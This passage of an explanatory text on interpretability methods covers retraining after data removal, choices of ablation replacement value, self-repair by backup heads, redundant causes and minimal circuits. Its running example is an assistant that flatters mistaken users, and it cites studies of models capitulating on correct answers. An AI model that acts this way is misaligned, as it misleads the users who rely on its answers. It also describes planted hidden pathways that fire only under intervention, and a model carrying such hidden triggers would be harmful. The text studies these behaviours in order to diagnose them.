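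Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, constructs an example in which replaying the saved log and letting the model continue on its own give effects with opposite signs. Rege also proves that, in general, even knowing the result of every possible replay is not enough to determine what would happen if the model continued on its own. One exception is when the model affects later data only through its choice of actions, the probabilities of those actions are known, and the recorded data cover the actions the altered model would take. Scores calculated from a saved log of reinforcement learning are therefore evidence about the replay, and may mislead about a real change to the training process.

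### Removing the sentences with the highest scores

The most direct way to check a score is to delete the training sentences it ranks highest and retrain. Dai and colleagues did this for the 15 grammatical phenomena that Patil and colleagues had filtered. They trained five models on the full corpus of 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and estimated the influence of every sentence on each phenomenon.

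Accuracy could not serve as the measure of behaviour, because it jumps between right and wrong and so has no usable gradient. They used a smooth substitute:

margin = log-probability of the grammatical sentence − log-probability of the ungrammatical one

loss = log(1 + e^(−margin))

This loss is most sensitive to pairs that the model gets wrong or barely gets right. For each phenomenon, Dai and colleagues set aside the sentences that the filter identified as containing it and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They retrained without these sentences and, in separate runs, without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Then they tested the models on sentence pairs that had not been used in the scoring.

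| Test | Full corpus | Without random sentences | Without influential sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement with regular and irregular plurals | 92.6% | 93.1% | 89.9% |
| Agreement across a relative clause | 73.6% | 76.5% | 64.2% |
| "Ever" and similar words with "only" | 81.9% | 83.9% | 42.0% |
| "It's herself who Karen criticized" | 55.4% | 50.7% | 6.3% |

Removing the influential sentences did more damage than removing random ones for all 15 phenomena and all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing 60,000 sentences chosen for the vocabulary they shared with the test did much less damage, so shared vocabulary does not explain the result. The damage was also specific to each phenomenon, with a median loss of 11.4 points when its own influential sentences were removed and 0.3 points when another phenomenon's were.

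The direct examples stayed in the corpus throughout, so the influential sentences, as a group, made a difference even when direct evidence was available. This fits the partly additive pattern that Misra and Mahowald found. Some of these sentences were plausibly related to the tested construction. For instance, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" supports choosing the right reflexive after a longer and more complicated subject. Others were examples of the construction itself with words that the filter did not look for, such as "those products" in the test on "this sketch" and "these sketches".

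A score of 6.3% is far below chance, which means that the model consistently prefers the wrong sentence. The procedure removes the sentences that most favour the right form, so the remaining data may favour the wrong one. A large drop therefore shows that a well-chosen removal can shift the model's preference, but not that the model had learned the rule only from the removed sentences. The drops also tended to be larger for phenomena that the models had not learned well before the removal.

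The list may also be incomplete. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions may miss a set of redundant sentences that would have an effect only if all of them were removed. Their experiment also tests only the ranking of the scores, since they did not check whether removing a sentence with twice the score has twice the effect.

### Looking for data that is known to matter

Sindlinger and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, first removing sentences with a known property and retraining to confirm that the removal mattered, then checking whether influence scores from the full model ranked those sentences highly. They tested four grammatical phenomena with training sets of 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, far more text than in earlier experiments of this kind. The table gives the results for the largest set. The last column shows how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences,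 on average, came from the removed data with the best of three influence methods.

| Test pair | All data | Filtered data | Removed data in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The boy hurt himself/herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| "I'm not playing/I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | about 50% |
| "Which girls ran/Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | about 50% |
| "There are few/all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |

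Filtering brought accuracy on three of the four phenomena down to about chance or below. The second test had only 100 pairs, so 54% is not clearly different from 50%. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect their filter missed some examples of the fourth phenomenon, which was also easy to learn.

The effect of filtering depended on scale. With 68 million tokens, filtering raised accuracy on "himself" from 58.1% to 61.7%. A team that had worked only at that scale might have concluded that direct examples were unnecessary, when the model had barely learned the rule from them. The scoring method also affects the comparison, because the tokeniser splits "himself" into two tokens and leaves the other reflexives whole. When each sentence's score is divided by its length, filtering the full 5.6 billion tokens lowers accuracy from 62.1% to 49.6%, half the drop in the table.

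The results for facts look quite different. Sindlinger and colleagues tested facts such as which country has Warsaw as its capital, and counted a fact as learned only if the model chose the right answer in three different wordings. They tested only facts whose two names appeared together at least ten times in the training text. Removing the sentences containing both names, along with others that mentioned only the less common names, lowered accuracy from 18.8% to 15.1% in one corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% in Wikipedia.

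These small net differences combine much larger losses and gains. In the first corpus, the full model had learned about 113 of 601 facts, and the filtered model failed on 52 of those. It must also have got about 30 right that the full model had got wrong. In Wikipedia, the filtered model lost 261 of about 660 facts and gained roughly 160. Some of the gains occur because filtering also weakens wrong answers. With less text about Warsaw, the model is less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic. Chance probably also contributes, since the two models were trained on their data in different orders and each was trained only once. The net loss of 3 to 4 points is therefore a poor guide to how often a fact depended on the removed sentences.

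In the search, the researchers used only test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. Even then, sentences that mentioned both names in a fact made up at most 35% of the top ten in the first corpus and 26% in Wikipedia. An ordinary keyword search did better than every influence method on "himself", where its top ten all came from the removed data. It did about as well on "Which girls ran?" and worse on the rest.

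Other highly ranked sentences are not necessarily errors. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model choose "himself", and most of the other highly ranked sentences for grammar had a similar connection. For facts in Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one of the two names. Fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22% of the top ten, and they overlap with this group because most mention a correct name. They probably ranked highly because the method adjusts for the size of each gradient and so favours very short texts. Sindlinger and colleagues did not retrain without each kind of sentence, which is the only way to show which kinds mattered.

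Their results still count against the common practice of using such rankings to rule out text that doesn't score highly. Retraining had already shown that removing the sentences together changed the model's results on these items, yet many of the highest-ranked texts in the grammar tests were not among those sentences. A developer who finds no forum threads among the ten highest-scoring documents for a flattering reply therefore has little reason to conclude that the forum text did not contribute to it.

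## When knocking out a component changes the behaviour

A knockout tests a claim about a component directly, whereas checking an attribution score requires retraining. When the developers of the flattering assistant knocked out one attention head, it agreed with mistaken users in 15 conversations out of 100, down from 60. The meaning of this result depends on what they replaced the head with.

In a transformer, each attention head and each feed-forward block (a layer of neurons that processes one position of the text at a time) reads from a shared list of numbers and adds its own output to that list. Later components read the sum. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so researchers who remove a component must replace its output with something. Even zero is a number that later components have to process, and they may never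 have received it in training.

### What to put in the component's place

Researchers commonly use five replacements, and each poses a different counterfactual question.

| Replacement | What would the model do if the component … |
|---|---|
| Zero | added nothing to the list? |
| Its average output over many prompts | gave its average output whatever the prompt? |
| Its output on a random other prompt | responded to a different prompt from the rest of the network? |
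| Its output on a matched prompt | missed only the detail that differs between the two prompts? |
| The constant that does least harm | carried no information about the prompt, but disturbed the rest as little as possible? |

Suppose an attention head outputs 9 when the user has stated no opinion and 11 when the user has. Replacing its output with zero tests both whether the assistant needs a number near 10 and whether it needs the difference between 9 and 11. Replacing it with 9 when the user has stated an opinion tests only whether the assistant needs the difference. If flattery stops with zero but continues with 9, the assistant doesn't rely on this head to learn that the user has stated an opinion.

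Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two kinds of harm deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the prompt. Spoofing happens when the replacement misinforms later components, either by making the prompt look like a different one or by putting the network into a state that never arose in training. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant a* that keeps the altered model closest to the intact one:

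a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss between the model's output with the component set to a and its normal output

Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with a*, the constant that gives the lowest average loss. No other replacement unrelated to the prompt does less harm, because the expected loss from a random replacement is the average of the losses from using each of its possible values as a constant, which can't be lower than the loss from the best constant. If replacing the output with zero does more harm than a*, the extra harm must come from spoofing, since neither constant carries any information about the prompt.

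Li and Janson tested GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which it completes with "John". For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from replacing the component's output with zero, 33.0% of the loss from using its average, and 17.7% of the loss from using its value on a random prompt. At least 89% of the harm from zeroing a typical component therefore came from using zero as the replacement value.

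The choice between setting a unit's output to zero and replacing it with its average sometimes matters little. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods in seven models. In five of them, the average outputs were close to zero, so the drops in accuracy from the two methods had a correlation of at least 0.988. In GPT-2, where many averages are not close to zero, the correlation was only 0.541.

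The choice of replacement values can matter more when researchers test whether a circuit is enough on its own by keeping it and replacing everything else. In *Through the Looking Glass*, three kinds of replacement gave results within seven points of each other when the circuit was removed. When only the circuit was kept, the model's original prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros elsewhere, but in 3% with values from other prompts. Zeroing had also removed components that worked against the prediction, which made the circuit look more capable than it was.

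### A group of neurons that seemed to carry the answer

A constant signal can pass most of the usual tests for a circuit. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured the margin, the model's raw score for the correct letter minus its raw score for the wrong one, then searched two layers for neurons that lowered the margin when zeroed and picked 12. Zeroing all 12 at the last token of the prompt lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect.

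The effects of knocking out each neuron alone also added up almost exactly to the effect of knocking out the whole group. The pattern held for reworded questions, and on ten new questions, knocking out the same 12 neurons lowered the margin by 24%. Many readers would have accepted these results as evidence of a circuit for recalling capitals.

Yavuz then replaced the neurons' values with those they take on other capital questions, and the margin hardly changed, even when the values came from questions whose correct answer was the other letter. If the group had encoded the choice between A and B, those values should have pushed the model towards the wrong answer. The neurons' outputs were nearly the same for every question. Their typical size was 2.53, and they typically differed from their average by only 0.12.

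Zeroing had removed a steady signal that the model needs for its normal margin, but there is no sign that this signal carries the answer. The group resembles an enabling condition, as English text is for flattery. It might still carry something that all these questions share, such as their two-option format, since substituting values from other capital questions would preserve that information. The experiment covers only one small model, and the correct letter stays ahead even after the margin falls by 27%.

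*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger effect in LLaMA2-7B. A few values in the model's residual stream reach about 2,600, when the median is 0.2, and they barely change from one text to another. Setting four of them to zero cut average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, about what guessing would give. Setting them to their averages instead left accuracy at 68.94%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values did no harm, but that comparison alone would not have shown that the four act as constants.

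### Replacements that open a new route

An intervention can also produce the expected answer by a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push internal signals outside their natural range, and notes that some experiments multiply these signals by up to 15. This is harmless if the unusual part of the signal doesn't affect later components, but misleading if it does.

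In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether interventions can succeed through pathways a model doesn't normally use, by planting such pathways in four language models. The pathways were silent on every test prompt and became active only when an intervention pushed the model's internal signals beyond their usual range. By switching the pathways off again, Liu and Chen could tell which successful interventions had depended on them. In one task, they tried to make a model continue "The king from Paris said that" with "she", using a method that learns which direction in the internal signals to replace. With the three more detectable kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of the method's successes got most of their effect from the planted pathway.

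On this task, two common measures of how far the altered signal was from natural signals did worse than chance at identifying the false successes. The planted pathways prove only that the error is possible. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on unusual activity in single neurons. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in a verb-agreement search that Liu and Chen deliberately kept away from the main signal. The risk seems greatest when researchers let a program search for whatever replacement works.

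### From an average effect to a necessary mechanism

Suppose the developers choose a sensible replacement and agreement still falls from 60 to 15. Joshi and colleagues argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that this supports less than researchers often claim:

1. The experiment shows that intervening on a component changes the output on average, over a set of prompts.
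2. Calling the component *the* mechanism adds that the behaviour needed it and that no other mechanism would do.
3. Necessity is about a particular case: would the output for this prompt have been different without the component? To answer, one needs a structural model (a set of equations like those of Halpern and Pearl) and a decision about what to hold fixed.
4. Uniqueness requires further evidence that rules out other pathways.
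5. The average effect therefore establishes neither necessity nor uniqueness.

The average effect of a knockout does not establish its effect on a particular reply. A net fall of 45 flattering replies could mean that the knockout stopped 45, or that it stopped 55 and caused 10 new ones. Averaging over more conversations would not reveal which replies changed.

However, the developers can close this gap by looking at the conversations one by one. Medical researchers rely on averages because they can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it, but developers can run a network on the same prompt with and without the intervention. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, notes that the network has no extra randomness inside it, so the prompt and the intervention together determine the output. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) likewise treats a simple network as a causal model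 whose equations come from its weights and fixed functions.

Joshi and colleagues write that standard patching (replacing an internal value during a run) lacks the structural model that a counterfactual needs. But for claims about heads and neurons, the network itself is that model. Under their own formula, a component is necessary if setting it to zero on one prompt changes the output, and developers can check this with one additional run. If the assistant chooses its words at random, they must use the same random numbers in both runs. The result applies only to setting the component to zero, and might be different for another replacement.

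The objection is stronger when a claim is about a concept, such as deference to the user. The network's equations contain no variable labelled "deference", so working out what the assistant would have done without deference requires evidence about which internal signals correspond to it and what else those signals do.

It also doesn't follow logically that the head is uniquely necessary. Even if the knockout stopped flattery in every possible conversation, other heads could be just as indispensable, in the way that forum text and preference training can both be needed. Another argument against uniqueness, that a different pathway may be equally sufficient, needs qualifying because, by Mackie's four-step proof, if flattery stops in a conversation, no other complete pathway was operating in the altered run. Another pathway may explain the 15 conversations in which flattery survived. The intact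 model may also have had another pathway that the replacement value disrupted, which is a further reason to be wary of using zeros as the replacement value.

Only the step to untested conversations depends on the sample. If the developers draw n conversations at random from a stated population and score each between 0 and 1, a standard bound that Asiaee uses gives a 95% margin of error of

√(ln 40 ÷ 2n)

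For 100 conversations the margin is about 14 percentage points, and a margin of 5 points would take 738 conversations. The bound assumes that the developers fix the number of conversations in advance. If they keep checking the results and stop when they like them, they need a wider margin. A larger sample also doesn't help with kinds of conversation that the population leaves out, such as attempts to trick the assistant.

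### Controls that narrow the conclusion

Even a clear effect on individual prompts may reflect general damage to the network. The simplest control is to knock out the same number of random components. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that knocking out five heads selected for mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on school mathematics problems by 40.6% when the heads were set to zero and by 36.3% when they were set to an average. Knocking out five random heads lowered it by about 6%. In the study of syntactic agreement, setting selected units to an average lowered accuracy by 7.88%, but doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82%, so most of the drop can be explained without reference to grammar.

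Random components are a weak baseline, because many of them may contribute little to any task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) also compared the circuits of different tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models. For most tasks, zeroing a circuit of attention heads and feed-forward blocks did more damage than zeroing a random set of the same size and composition. But for circuits found with one common search method, knocking out a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than knocking out another task's circuit. These circuits consisted largely of the same feed-forward blocks.

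Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific, with a gap of 29.4 points, although few neurons recurred across examples of the same task. The developers of the flattering assistant could use this control by knocking out heads that matter for translation and checking whether the assistant still flatters. They should also knock out the flattery head and check whether the assistant can still translate.

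The developers could adapt Yavuz's replacement values to control for content. They could record the head's output in a conversation where the user asks a neutral question in nearly the same wording, then insert that output into the conversation where the user states a mistaken opinion. If flattery falls, the relevant information is among the few things that differ between the two conversations. If flattery falls only when zeros replace the head's output, the head may just be supplying a constant.

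A further control is to remove something that resembles the suspected cause but has failed an earlier test. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) used this control in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, a study of capitulation, the tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user objects. They asked models trivia questions, objected to the correct answers, and recorded which ones the models replaced with wrong answers. For each model, they compared its internal signals when it gave in with its signals when it held firm on the same question under a different kind of objection, then averaged the differences to get that model's capitulation direction.

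Before removing a direction, they tested whether it could separate the two outcomes on questions not used to find it. Guessing scores 0.5 on this test and perfect separation scores 1. A direction passed if it scored at least 0.70 and beat directions computed from shuffled labels. They then removed the part of the signal along the direction at every layer.

| Model | Validation score | Change in rate of giving in | 95% interval |
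|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 (pass) | −4.8 points | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 (narrow pass) | +1.4 points | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 (fail) | −2.1 points | −5.9 to +2.1 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell by about a quarter, from 17.8% to 13.0%. Qwen2.5-1.5B showed no clear effect, which Aamir and Bin Adil take as evidence that the procedure doesn't just disturb a model in some general way. They also conclude that the quality of a direction predicts whether removing it has an effect.

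The control is limited because the failed direction comes from a different, much smaller model, which may respond differently to any removal. The interval for the smaller model's result also includes a fall of 4.8 points, so the difference between the two Qwen models could easily be due to chance. Removing a failed or random direction from Qwen2.5-7B would be a better test. Removing a direction also sets the signal along it to zero, so a further run that sets the signal to its average value instead would show whether the model needed only a constant.

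The Llama result is evidence against a drop as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B, though the software used for this test made the Llama model repeat itself in 13% of replies, whether or not the direction was removed. Small effects like these are sensitive to how the model is run. When Aamir and Bin Adil ran one model at lower numerical precision, about one reply in ten received a different label. They conclude only that the direction plays a causal part in capitulation in Qwen2.5-7B, and that three quarters of the behaviour remains without it.

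### What follows about the model and its training data

Suppose the head in the flattering assistant passes all these tests. Agreement falls whether the developers replace the head's output with an average value or with its output from a matched neutral conversation. Replacing random heads or translation heads has no such effect, and the assistant's other abilities remain intact. The developers may then conclude that, in conversations like those they tested, this assistant's flattery depends on information the head carries about the user's message. In each conversation where the flattery stopped, the head's normal output was necessary in those circumstances, given the replacement they used, though other heads may be equally necessary.

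These results do not identify the training data that the assistant needed to learn the habit. A knockout result depends only on the finished weights, the prompt and the replacement. If training on product reviews instead of forum text would have produced the same weights, every knockout would give the same result either way. Without the forum text, training might also have produced the same habit through different heads. Aamir and Bin Adil suggest that training data or post-training shapes capitulation, but they base this on differences between the Qwen and Llama families, not on the knockouts.

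A knockout and a new training run can lead to different conclusions about whether a component is necessary. Removing the huge constants from the trained LLaMA2-7B reduces its performance to chance. But when Sun and colleagues trained new models with extra parameters that could supply a constant signal directly to the attention heads, those models did not develop the huge values. This experiment changed the architecture and not the data, but it shows that a component that a trained model needs may have been replaceable when training began.

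## When knocking out a component changes nothing

Suppose the developers knock out a different attention head, and the assistant still agrees with mistaken users in 60 of 100 conversations. The head may still contribute to flattery. Other components may have made up for its loss within the same run of the model, an effect researchers call self-repair. The knockout may also have weakened the tendency to flatter, but not enough to change any reply.

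### Backup heads

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how GPT-2 small completes a sentence that mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a drink to". The model ranked the correct name, here Mary, above the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. The researchers traced most of this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some detect that one name occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and three "name mover" heads late in the network copy the remaining name to the output.

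When Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers, other heads began to copy the name instead. These backup heads do not normally do this, so someone who knocked out only the backups would see no reason to count them as part of the circuit. This is a case of preemption, like Billy's stone arriving after Suzy's. Wang and colleagues could observe it because they could read each head's output during the run, which developers who have only the final scores of two training runs cannot do.

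"Interpretability in the Wild" also uses a technique called path patching to stop backup heads from compensating when one attention head is changed. It replaces that head's output with its value from another sentence and keeps the other heads at their original values. The change in the final scores then shows what the head itself contributes. Halpern's modified definition of causation uses the same reasoning. In his example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it first. Her throw counts as a cause because the definition lets us hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle.

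Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern on a larger scale in an initial test on the feed-forward blocks. The model still did well when they knocked out any single block except the first, but it could not do the task at all when they knocked out every block after the first. The blocks may be able to replace one another, or a network missing 11 of its 12 feed-forward blocks may be too damaged to do anything. They left this question for later work.

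### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a much larger model, with 7 billion weights. They gave it factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played, and knocked out whole attention layers by inserting their outputs from 15 other prompts. They measured a layer's importance in two ways:

- The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the raw score of the model's preferred answer.
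- The total effect is how far that score falls when they knock out the layer and let all later layers respond.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since a knockout also deprives later layers of information. In the examples examined closely, an attention layer after the missing one contributed much more than usual, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Feed-forward blocks late in the network normally lower the score of the preferred answer, and after the knockout many of them lowered it less.

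Suppose a layer directly adds 10 points to the score of a flattering reply. After the knockout, a later attention layer adds 6 points instead of 1, and a feed-forward block subtracts 1 point instead of 4. The score falls by 10 − 5 − 3 = 2 points, so the layer's direct effect is 10 and its total effect is 2. Only the attention layer is a backup in the philosophers' sense, because the feed-forward block just subtracts less when there is less to counteract.

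The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages it to develop backup components. Self-repair therefore does not depend on dropout. The compensation was only partial, however, and McGrath and colleagues could not tell whether the later layer restored just the score of this answer or also the information that other layers would have taken from the missing one. They note that finding out would require knocking out several layers together.

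### Mueller's argument about redundant causes

Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that researchers who knock out components one at a time will systematically miss redundant causes. Mueller expects redundancy to be common because developers can often delete many of a network's weights, or train a smaller network to imitate it, with little loss of performance. This is evidence that networks have spare capacity, but it does not show that any particular behaviour has two sufficient causes.

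Two components can be redundant because either one alone brings the output close to its ceiling. Suppose a signal x starts at 0, two heads each add 4 to it, and the assistant agrees with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The assistant agrees 50% of the time with neither head, 98.2% with one and 99.97% with both. Knocking out either head alone lowers the rate by less than 2 percentage points, while knocking out both lowers it by almost 50. A researcher who knocks out heads one at a time and ignores effects below 5 points would leave both out of the circuit.

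Mueller answers two objections. The first is that missing a few causes is acceptable when there are so many combinations to test. Mueller replies that the omissions would not be random. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, researchers will keep overlooking the same kinds. The second is that effects in neural networks come in degrees, so a redundant component should still have some measurable influence. But researchers usually set a threshold for including a component in a circuit, as in the example, which reduces a graded effect to a yes-or-no decision.

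Mueller also concedes that nobody had yet shown true overdetermination in a large language model. Backup heads and the Hydra effect are cases of preemption. When several components contribute to one effect, their contributions often add up, so knocking out each one has a visible effect. These concessions don't refute the logical point, but they leave open how often single knockouts miss anything important.

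Mueller writes that in cases of preemption, single knockouts would reveal the active component but not its backup. This is true only if the backup compensates partially or researchers measure the direct effect. If the backup compensates fully, knocking out either component leaves the output unchanged, so researchers who measure total effects find neither.

A component can also affect a later component without noticeably changing the output. Earlier researchers studied how Pythia-70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists. They found an internal feature (a pattern of activity with a recognisable meaning) that promotes the next number, but their circuit did not show what activated it. Mueller repeated the search, but measured each component's effect on this feature instead of on the predicted token, and found a chain from detectors of single numbers, through detectors of number sequences,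 to detectors of increasing sequences.

The philosopher Cameron Yetman reaches a similar conclusion about knockouts in *Representation in large language models* (2025), which sets out four jointly sufficient conditions for an internal state to represent something. One is that the state plays a causal role in the model's behaviour. If altering the state changes the relevant behaviour, that is evidence of such a role, but a lack of change is not evidence against one. The behaviour may be overdetermined, as when burning grease and a lightning strike start a house fire at the same time.

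Yetman adds that researchers in effect have a time machine, since they can rerun a model on the same input and remove a different suspected cause each time. If the house burns without the grease fire and also without the lightning, Yetman says, we learn that the fire was overdetermined. But the house would also burn both times if a candle alone had started the fire. To tell these cases apart, we would need a third trip that prevents both the grease fire and the lightning.

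### Breaking a working run and repairing a broken one

Mueller recommends testing components in two directions, following a 2024 guide by Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda. The developers of the flattering assistant would start with two matched conversations, one in which the user states a mistaken opinion and the assistant flatters them, and one in which the user asks a neutral question and it does not. They can replace a head's output in the flattering conversation with its output from the neutral one to test whether the flattery stops. They can also do the reverse to test whether flattery appears in the neutral conversation.

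Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe the first direction as a test of necessity and the second as a test of sufficiency. Each finds causes that the other misses, as with removing factors from a full recipe and adding them to an empty one:

| How two heads produce flattery | Break the working run at one head | Repair the broken run at one head |
|---|---|---|
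| Both are needed | Flattery stops | Flattery stays absent |
| Either is enough, and both are active | Flattery continues | Flattery returns |
| One is active and the other is its backup | Flattery continues | Flattery returns only with the active head |

The last row assumes a backup that compensates fully. In the flattering conversation, the backup's output contains no flattery signal because the active head is already supplying it, so copying that output into the neutral conversation has no effect. Testing in both directions therefore misses the backup. To find it, the developers have to knock out the active head first and then test the rest of the network again.

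The head is sufficient only in combination with everything the two conversations share, such as the English language and the chat format, because the repaired run still has all of that. For cases without a matched pair, Mueller suggests a more general version in which researchers force a high value into an inactive component. This can detect a redundant cause, but values outside the normal range may make the model use a route it never normally uses.

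### Answers with a margin to spare

Knockouts can also fail to change an answer because the model strongly preferred it to begin with. In a second experiment, Yavuz gave two-step questions to three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights, such as who killed the father of the Lion King's main character. The first step is to identify the main character, Simba, and the final answer is Scar. For each of 32 cases that the models had answered correctly, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and replaced their values at the end of the prompt with those from a question about the first step alone. In 28 cases, the model then preferred the first-step answer, such as Simba instead of Scar. Replacing the values of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

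Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Changing the whole group was rarely necessary. For the Lion King question, four neurons were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In many cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer. This depended on the margin, here between the right answer and the first-step answer. Non-overlapping subsets each flipped the answer in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger one. (A margin of 4 means that the right answer is about 55 times as likely as the other.)

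If altering either of two separate groups of neurons ruins the right answer, that answer depends on both groups staying at or near their normal values, so neither group is a backup for the other. The two alterations are alternative causes of the wrong answer.

The link with the margin may be mostly arithmetic, because the neurons' effects were nearly additive. If they were exactly additive and all pushed the same way, two separate subsets could each overcome the margin only if the whole group's effect was at least twice the margin, a condition that is easier to meet when the margin is small. Yavuz also chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, and the high-margin cases involve partly different questions and models, so the pattern should be tested again.

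The margin was at least 4.6 in the four cases where even the full group did not flip the answer. A knockout that lowers a margin from 8 to 3 removes most of the model's preference for an answer without changing the answer. As with data removals, counting flattering replies would not reveal this drop.

### A search for a backup that found none

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for redundancy in how four models distinguish living from non-living causes. "The victim was examined by the" should continue with a person, such as a doctor, while "The victim was blinded by the" is more likely to continue with a thing. For each prompt, they compared the average raw score of several hundred nouns for people with that of several hundred nouns for things.

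They ranked the connections between components by their estimated importance and measured how much of the behaviour a set of connections could restore:

faithfulness = (score after restoring the connections − score on the "thing" prompt) ÷ (score on the "person" prompt − score on the "thing" prompt)

A faithfulness of 1 means full restoration and 0 means none. The smallest circuits they found with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 contained 1.74% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and between 7% and 13% in the other models. When they started from the intact model and disabled only the 20 top-ranked connections, faithfulness fell below 0.1 in all four models. None of the other sets of 20 high-ranking connections they tried brought it below 0.58.

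Punzo and colleagues then removed the whole circuit and repeated the search in what was left. The best new circuit had a faithfulness of 0.0004. When they removed only the top 20 connections before searching again, the best new circuit had a faithfulness of 0.06. They conclude that there is no strong, compact backup, but do not rule out redundancy spread over many connections.

The repeated search adds less than it seems to. If disabling 20 connections ends the behaviour, no complete backup was operating in that run, by the same reasoning as Mackie's proof. The repeated search could only have found a pathway that works by itself but that another part of the network was blocking.

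The animacy experiment could also have missed backups like those found in GPT-2. GPT-2's backup name movers take over a late step and presumably depend on the same early steps as the heads they replace, so disabling an early step would stop both. One of the most important connections for animacy is an early one, from the input to the first feed-forward block, which seems to prepare information about the verb for later components. To find a similar backup for animacy, researchers would have to disable only the late connections and check whether other late components take over.

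### Several circuits for one behaviour

If a network contains alternative pathways, more than one circuit may correctly explain the same behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to examine completely. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried every possible circuit, deleting the rest of the network each time, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they found an average of 536 consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates.

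Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with networks of different sizes, and no network had exactly one such explanation. The number of explanations grew quickly with network size but fell as a network had to learn more functions at once, at least up to four. That gives some reason to expect fewer explanations in language models, which have to do many things with the same weights, although the researchers respond that someone would have to demonstrate this.

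The figure of 85 probably overstates the number of different mechanisms. Any accurate circuit counted, so the total can include the same working core with various superfluous parts attached. Makou and colleagues found something similar in real language models. They tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, on a simple copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D" and later must continue "A B C" with "D". They ran an automated circuit search 15 times per model, varying how common the copied tokens were in the training data.

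The 75 resulting circuits differed in structure, even between repeated searches with equally common tokens. Yet circuits found with rare tokens generally worked for common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable versions of the same mechanism. They also trained small networks to use two different rules depending on a cue. Their tests detected this difference, so they can distinguish real differences from superficial ones.

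Alternative circuits can matter a great deal when people want to control a model. Developers who find and disable one circuit that is enough to produce flattery will still have a flattering assistant if a second circuit is also enough. This weakens a reply that Méloux and colleagues consider, which is that uniqueness doesn't matter as long as an explanation helps people predict or control a model.

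### Four meanings of "minimal"

One way to narrow down the candidates is to demand a circuit without superfluous parts. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that this demand can mean four different things. Their example is a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six parts:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = x₁, v₃ = x₁, v₄ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₆ = 0

The output combines all six parts with XOR. Since two equal values cancel out, the output is always x₂.

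| Kind of minimal circuit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

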